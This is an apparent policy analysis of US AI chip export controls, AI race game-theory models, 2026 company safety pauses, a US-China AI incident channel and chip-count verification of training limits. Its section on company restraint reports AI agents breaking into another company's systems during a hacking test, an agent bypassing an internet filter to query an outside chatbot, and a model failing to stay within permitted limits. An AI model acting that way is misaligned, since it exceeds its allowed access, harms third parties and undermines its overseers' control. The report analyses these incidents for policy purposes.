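Huang campaigned against the GAIN AI Act and said it would do the United States more harm than the Diffusion Rule. Congress dropped the bill in the same week that Trump approved H200 sales to China. Yet the licensing rule that BIS issued in January 2026 includes a version of the bill's main idea by requiring exporters to show that sales to China won't delay American orders. Congressional influence is more plausible here than in any other decision. The bill had already passed one chamber, and adopting its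 most popular requirement made it harder for supporters to argue that they still needed a law. But BIS could have come up with the requirement on its own, since chips were obviously scarce.

The AI OVERWATCH Act follows the procedure for large arms sales, in which the president notifies Congress and lawmakers can vote to stop the sale. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with such a vote, partly because the president can veto the result. The bill's notice requirement would probably have more effect than the vote. Licence applications are confidential, and the public learned about the 879,000 approved chips only because the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used a power in the 2018 export control law to release the figures. BIS had approved the last of those chips six months before the release. With 30 days' notice, lawmakers could have objected before Tencent got its licence.

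The Remote Access Security Act would matter even though BIS has issued its own rule, because a company could challenge that rule and a future administration could repeal it as quickly as this one issued it. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. A challenger would have a difficult case, since the 2018 law exempts export controls from the usual procedures for judicial review, but an explicit law would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority.

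### Democratic control from January 2027

Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling a push for strict controls on high-end AI chips.

Democrats will find it easier to investigate than to legislate. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republicans to reach that threshold. Some might join them, since Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, have pressed for tighter controls under a president of their own party, but it is less clear how many would vote to override his veto. Supporters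 will therefore probably keep attaching chip measures to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject.

Democratic chairmen will not need such a majority to investigate. They will be able to demand documents and summon witnesses, and the heads of the relevant committees will have the power Mast used to publish licence data. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal have already told Lutnick to preserve his records on Nvidia, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. The same article, citing CBS News, says Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. Democrats could also examine the Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, which Republican chairmen had less reason to pursue.

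An official who expects to explain a licence in public has a reason to refuse it or attach stricter conditions. That could slow H200 approvals, and possibly approvals for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, without any new law. It could also make Beijing more careful, because restoring its minerals ban in January would give supporters of tighter controls an argument just as they were looking for Republican votes.

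## Competition and restraint on AI safety

A government that fears losing an AI race has reason to deny chips to its rival and to hurry its own developers. Haste could make AI systems more dangerous for everyone, including the winner. Supporters of chip controls argue that a longer American lead would leave time for caution. Opponents argue that the controls make both the United States and China rush, because each comes to treat slowing down as losing. Both claims can now be compared with what happened in 2026, when American developers held back several times while President Trump urged them not to.

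### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, and the other teams' precautions don't affect that probability.

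A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower stays out of a reckless contest as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means

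s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader takes exactly that much care, up to the maximum of 1. Any more would tempt the follower to take less care and overtake it.

| Leader's margin (Δ) | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Halving enmity increases the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead. Chip controls could affect both enmity and the lead. If they increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also increase enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls slightly, from 40% to 37.5%. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and nobody has measured their effect on either.

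Adding teams makes this kind of race more dangerous, because the two strongest teams are then likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

Knowing the teams' capabilities can also increase the danger. With two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to drop its precautions. Inspections that count chips could therefore increase the risk by showing each side how close its rival is. But if a slightly better team is only slightly more likely to win, open information can reduce the risk, because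 teams often learn that they are too far apart to compete.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a race with one finish line and one winner, but AI companies have so far released one system after another and copied each other's advances. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some precautions help a developer compete, because it may lose customers if its AI agents break into other companies' computers.

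### Why a shared disaster may not stop a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which even a large danger doesn't stop the players, who compete as if the risk were not there. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A country that races may win, but it faces a catastrophe with probability p. If it holds back while its rival races, it can't win, and it may still face the same catastrophe with probability p. The expected loss is then the same in both cases, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice.

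The calculation changes if holding back reduces p, for example because the rival slows down too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about whether a rival would follow. A country has much more reason for caution if it expects that it would be racing alone than if it expects its rival to race anyway.

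### When safer technology invites more risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. They find that making the riskiest technologies safer does less good than expected, and can do harm, if competitors are not yet using them.

Suppose a government can deploy a powerful AI system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance. The powerful system makes the government 20 percentage points more likely to win, and losing is half as bad as a disaster. The government will therefore accept up to 10 percentage points of extra disaster risk to use the powerful system. It deploys the weaker one because the powerful system adds 15.

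Researchers find a way to reduce the powerful system's risk to 12%. That is only 7 points above the current risk of 5%, so the government switches to the powerful system, and the chance of disaster rises to 12%. If losing were 80% as bad as a disaster, the government would have accepted up to 16 added points of risk and chosen the powerful system from the start. The same research would then have reduced the risk from 20% to 12%. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between moderate rivals, who were being careful because the technology was so dangerous.

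The result about gaps between competitors is more directly relevant to chip controls. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close will cut corners on safety in the hope of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

A small lead over a hostile rival can be worse than no lead. If relations between the United States and China are that hostile, controls that keep China slightly behind could encourage Chinese developers to take risks with safety, while controls that keep it far behind would discourage them. The measured gap between the two countries' AI models is about six months, which seems small enough to tempt Chinese developers to take those risks, though the theoretical model doesn't translate months into levels of capability. It also treats each country as a single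 decision-maker, and Chinese companies may care more about sales than about overtaking the United States.

### The claim that controls buy time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case for using chip controls to gain time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of that lead to learn to inspect the inner workings of AI models before building much more powerful ones. He made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and added that laws and industry standards would have to manage the race between companies within democracies.

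Anthropic gains commercially from the controls, which hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. The argument should still be judged on its merits.

If two countries progress at the same speed, a six-month lead pays for a six-month pause. It would also let the leader work at 80% of its rival's speed for two and a half years, because

time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (1 − leader's speed ÷ rival's speed)

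With a two-year lead, the leader could keep up the slower pace for ten years. Real leads are less predictable. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If a follower steals the leader's newest model, the lead disappears immediately, whatever happens to chip exports. But a follower that learns mostly by copying released products will also slow down when the leader stops releasing them. A pause in releases might then shrink the lead less than the formula suggests.

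A more basic difficulty is that several competing companies share the American lead over China. Chip controls don't widen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google, which buy chips in the same market. If these companies are only weeks apart, one of them can't safely pause for six months just because the best Chinese model is six months behind. They would have to slow down together, and an agreement between competitors to delay their products may violate antitrust law. Amodei's argument therefore depends on a government willing to restrain its own companies.

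Chip controls will make room for caution only if politicians are also willing to give up some of the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two priorities of those who favour a race to artificial general intelligence: avoiding rules or voluntary limits that would slow their own development, and slowing down competitors. Someone who holds that view will support chip controls as firmly as Amodei does, but will use the lead to move further ahead. Support for the controls is therefore weak evidence of support for caution.

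Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could hold AI talks with China because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A government that feels secure may well find it easier to talk. But Bessent was also defending the talks to an American audience, and a country that expects to stay ahead has less need to make concessions.

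### The claim that controls destroy trust

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told a panel in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations between the United States and China were damaging cooperation on AI risks. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo made a broader Western case in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article, arguing that the contest, including the chip restrictions, endangers both countries and that they should cooperate instead. Chinese commentators have applied the argument to the remote-access rule of November 2026. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said Washington had introduced "negative factors" and needed to address them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

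The United States and China have held talks on AI risk despite the strict American chip controls in place since October 2022. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026, and Xi asked for more coordination on AI risks three days after Washington announced the remote-access rule.

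Beijing sometimes withdraws from safety talks over unrelated disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It hasn't suspended the AI talks over chip controls, perhaps because it can use its minerals as leverage instead. It may also value the AI talks more than the nuclear ones.

The evidence better fits a milder version of the argument, that chip controls may be one reason neither government has accepted a limit on its own AI development. The two have kept talking, but they have agreed only to exchange views and warnings, which requires little trust. Chip controls are far from the only possible reason, since Axios also lists American sanctions on Chinese companies accused of helping Iran and a criminal case against a Californian mayor accused of acting for Beijing. Washington also loosened its chip policy in December 2025 by opening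 the way for H200 sales, but Beijing offered no limit on AI in return. Relations on AI seem to have followed the wider thaw between Trump and Xi more closely than changes in the chip rules.

The claim that rivalry makes slowing down look like defeat has much better support. In 2026, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow development, in order to maintain dominance over China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The United States was already ahead, which shows that a lead doesn't always make a government feel it has time to spare. The request doesn't show that chip controls caused the rivalry, which would probably exist without them.

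### Company restraint in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had promised to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This change closely resembles the race model, in which the leader's safety also depends on the size of its lead.

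A reasonable defence of the change is that if a careful company stops and a less careful one takes its place, the world gets the same technology with fewer precautions. But every company can use this defence. If each will pause only when it has the lead, and only one can have it, the others will not pause. Each company also judges its own lead, and has an interest in finding it too small to justify a pause.

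OpenAI held back several times in 2026 without waiting for a large lead over its competitors. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training a model through trial and reward) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

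A second pause followed in September. An agent in a training run had bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and had questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits.

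These decisions are hard to reconcile with a model in which close rivals abandon all precautions. Anthropic was competing very closely with OpenAI at the time and released a strong new model of its own on 22 September. The most likely explanation is that the danger was no longer remote or shared equally. OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI would have borne much of the blame for a second attack. In race models, a disaster harms everyone equally, but an ordinary security failure hurts the company responsible first.

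The known loss of time was also small. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, and OpenAI paused only part of its training. The September pause had no announced end date, so it could have meant a larger loss. OpenAI lost sales by shelving the release, but it could still use the model internally and learn from it. We can't infer from either decision what a developer would do if safety required it to give up a year.

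Amodei tried to turn separate pauses into a common policy. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that step, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though his company, Meta, had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

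The companies thus made a firm promise on the least demanding of the three proposals. An evaluator can see whether a company breaks its own rules, which makes promises between companies more believable. But slowing the companies down would also have required them to agree on a pace and the American government to permit or impose one.

### Trump's refusal to put on brakes

Trump rejected that idea. After the September summit with Xi, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That is about twice the usual estimate. Before the summit, he had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, Mint reports. Xi, by contrast, called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

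If Trump's figure is right, the United States had the kind of lead that Amodei wanted it to use for caution. Trump instead treated the lead as a reason to continue. The argument that export controls provide time for caution may still hold under another president, but under Trump, any extra time they provided has not led to a national policy of restraint.

He opposed new rules that could slow development but said the authorities could step in if necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). On 29 September he also signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it depends on the companies' existing incentives. An auditor who finds a serious problem can embarrass a company but can't order it to stop training.

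### The channel for AI incidents

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Their officials had already discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Arab48 reports that Bessent had said the talks covered out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. These are sensible subjects to start with, because neither government wants such an attack and either could mistake it for the other's work.

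The United States and China established a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents this text alongside the official Chinese one. The two are nearly identical, but the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The American text also schedules the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the Chinese text "in" November.

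Both texts omit details that matter more than those differences. The White House did not specify when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The White House also did not name the agencies that would run the channel. A 1971 American–Soviet agreement was more exact, requiring each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised event that could detonate a nuclear weapon.

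A channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Naming the responsible officials and testing the line regularly would slightly reduce the risk of an unanswered call. Keeping the channel separate from trade talks would also help, since Bessent has led the American side in both and either government might delay one to gain something in the other.

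Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue in a speech reported on 11 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This would be useful even between rivals, since an American developer loses little if a Chinese one learns to detect when an AI agent is trying to escape its restrictions. Some tests are more sensitive, because a good test for dangerous hacking skills also shows how to train a model in those skills.

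### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. According to Global Times, Xinhua attributed this appeal to Xi alone and reported no new agreement on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also listed human control of AI among the subjects discussed. The White House had not published an account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) appeared.

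Some press accounts went further, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reported that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Chinese accounts include no such agreement, though Beijing would have had good reason to announce one, since Xi had been asking for closer coordination. The safest conclusion is that the Shenzhen meeting maintained the September commitments without adding anything definite to them.

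The summit produced a more concrete result on nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Okaz's *البيت الأبيض*, though the United States did not publish the document. The article mentions nothing comparable for AI.

The talks so far might reduce the danger from a misunderstanding, but they don't require either country to slow its AI development. In the race model, they could lower enmity slightly. A limit on AI development would go further, because both countries could choose more safety at the same time, but each would want proof that the other was complying.

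### How chip counts could verify a limit on training

Chips make such proof possible because a very large training run needs many of them for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries agreed to use no more than 10^27 operations to train any model. That is about 160 times the training of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. The number of chips a developer would need to reach the limit is

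chips = limit ÷ (operations per second for each chip × training time in seconds)

Reaching the limit in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, each running at 400 trillion operations per second, or about 130,000 GB300s. A site with 10,000 chips would take years to reach it, so inspectors could concentrate on the few hundred largest sites and on groups of sites with very fast connections between them.

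Inspectors would start with each site's declared number of chips and check it against the import records, random counts and electricity records described earlier. This would show the most training the site could have done, but not whether it did any, because a company could use the same chips all year to run existing models for customers.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check what AI chips have been used for. The chips would regularly record a short fingerprint of the model parameters held in their memory, and the developer would declare its training runs, including the data and settings it used. An inspector could then pick some chips at random, repeat a small piece of the declared training and check whether the result matched the fingerprints. If a chip's records matched no declared run, the developer would have to explain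 what the chip had been used for.

This would require the developer to reveal its training methods to the inspector, or at least to a computer that both countries trusted, and the inspector to trust that nobody had altered the software that records the fingerprints. Chinese officials already suspected that Nvidia's H20 contained a backdoor, so they would probably want to examine any American chip that recorded its own use.

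Inspecting a data centre's wiring is a cruder but less intrusive check. During ordinary training, chips exchange updates to the model every few seconds. If a site divided its chips into small groups with only slow connections between them, each group could still run models for customers, but training a large model across the groups would be very hard. An inspector could confirm this arrangement by looking at the cables and switches, without reading any data.

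Developers can partly evade the wiring check by training on each group of chips separately and combining the results less often. Sending a trillion-parameter update over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. If the groups combined results only once every 500 steps, at ten seconds a step, they would have 83 minutes to send each update, so a connection less than twice as fast would be enough.

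Reinforcement learning causes a more serious problem because much of the work consists of generating and scoring answers or actions, which looks a lot like serving customers. OpenAI paused this kind of training in August. A limit that covered only the first stage of training would miss some of the work that worries developers most.

The limit would also weaken over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay under the same limit and match a model that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. The two governments would regularly have to negotiate a lower limit.

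### Why hidden chips matter more than hidden rules

The reliability of an agreement depends on an accurate count of the chips outside it. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two simultaneous runs at the illustrative limit. Its low estimate, 294,000, is nearly enough for one. Using the chips this way would be difficult because they are spread across many owners and locations, and a large run needs them together. American negotiators would still have to take the possibility into account.

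Smuggling therefore makes a future agreement harder as well as weakening the present controls. Licensed sales have an advantage that is usually overlooked. The exporter tells BIS who is buying the chips and how many, so those chips would already be on record when an agreement began. That advantage might not justify a sale that gave China much more compute, but it should count in the sale's favor.

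If an AI safety agreement were verified by counting chips, inspectors could learn about Nvidia's output from its own records and from TSMC's. To count Huawei's chips, they would need Beijing's consent to visit SMIC's factories and the companies that make the memory. That access becomes more important every year as Chinese production grows. Verification would be easiest while a few companies still make most of the chips.

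Information about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, and inspectors could reduce that danger by reporting only what the agreement requires. They might tell both governments that every large site is under the limit without saying how many chips either country has. Each side would then learn that the other was complying, but little about how close the other was in the race. Inspectors would have to decide before the first inspection what to do if one side failed to comply, because a vague report of a violation could cause the rush the agreement was meant to prevent.

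China would need a reason to accept all this, since a limit would make it harder to catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues that competitors can sometimes reduce risk through a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. If the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only when the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A laggard about to catch up wants more than the leader will offer, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share anything. Access to chips could be part of what the United States offers, as in the "Secure Chips Agreement" mentioned earlier. If the United States has already refused to sell its best chips, access to them would be a valuable offer, but only if Beijing still wants them when negotiations begin.

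### Large data centres outside both countries

Gulf data centres could make a limit easier to evade. If Qatar spent its whole allowance on GB300s, it would have enough chips for two simultaneous training runs at the illustrative limit. The full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would have enough for 19. An agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would let an American company train a model above the limit in Abu Dhabi. The agreement would therefore have to cover each country's companies abroad as well as its territory, and Gulf governments would have to admit inspectors.

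In some ways these are good places to inspect, because the data centres are large and mostly new, American companies will operate many of them, and the hosts have accepted checks on their customers in return for chips. In the UAE, though, American officials no longer see individual chip licence applications from approved buyers, so they have lost one of the easiest ways to count chips. The UAE's plan to disperse its data centres to protect them from Iranian attacks would also give inspectors more sites to visit.

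The customer checks under the November 2026 rule provide part of what a limit on training would need, but they are designed to show who rents the chips. A limit would also require data centres to report what their biggest customers, including American ones, do with the chips. Companies would object for the same reasons they object to inspections generally, and more strongly, because a competitor could learn a lot from the length and size of a training run.

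More compute in the Gulf could also add developers to the race. The UAE has trained its own language models, including the Falcon series. These are too far behind the best American and Chinese models to put much pressure on the leaders. In the race model, a distant third team hardly affects the winner's caution. The effect would be larger if a Gulf company caught up, or if a leading developer moved there to escape restrictions elsewhere.

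### Gulf licences and model safety

None of the published conditions for Gulf chip exports deals with the safety of models trained on the chips. The conditions are meant to keep chips and computing power from China and to protect what is inside the data centres. They don't require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, stop training if its safeguards fail, or report an AI agent that escapes its restrictions. Most of the detailed terms are unpublished and could include such a requirement, but neither the announcements nor the UAE rule mentions one.

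Washington could add a safety condition to its chip export licences with fairly little risk of losing sales. A licence might require the operator to report any training run above a set size and to let an independent evaluator test the model before release. Gulf buyers have no other supplier that could fill their large orders soon, so they would be more likely to accept than to turn to Huawei. The UAE accepted a similar bargain in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, when it gave up uranium enrichment in return for access to American nuclear technology.

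The obstacle is more likely to be in Washington than in the Gulf. The federal government would be asking QAI to accept duties that American developers have so far accepted only voluntarily, and a president who refuses to slow American companies has little reason to put conditions that slow development into a foreign company's licence. Incident reports might be an easier place to start, because the United States has already agreed to exchange warnings with China. An operator in Doha whose AI agents attacked a foreign network would then have to tell American officials, who could pass the warning to Beijing.
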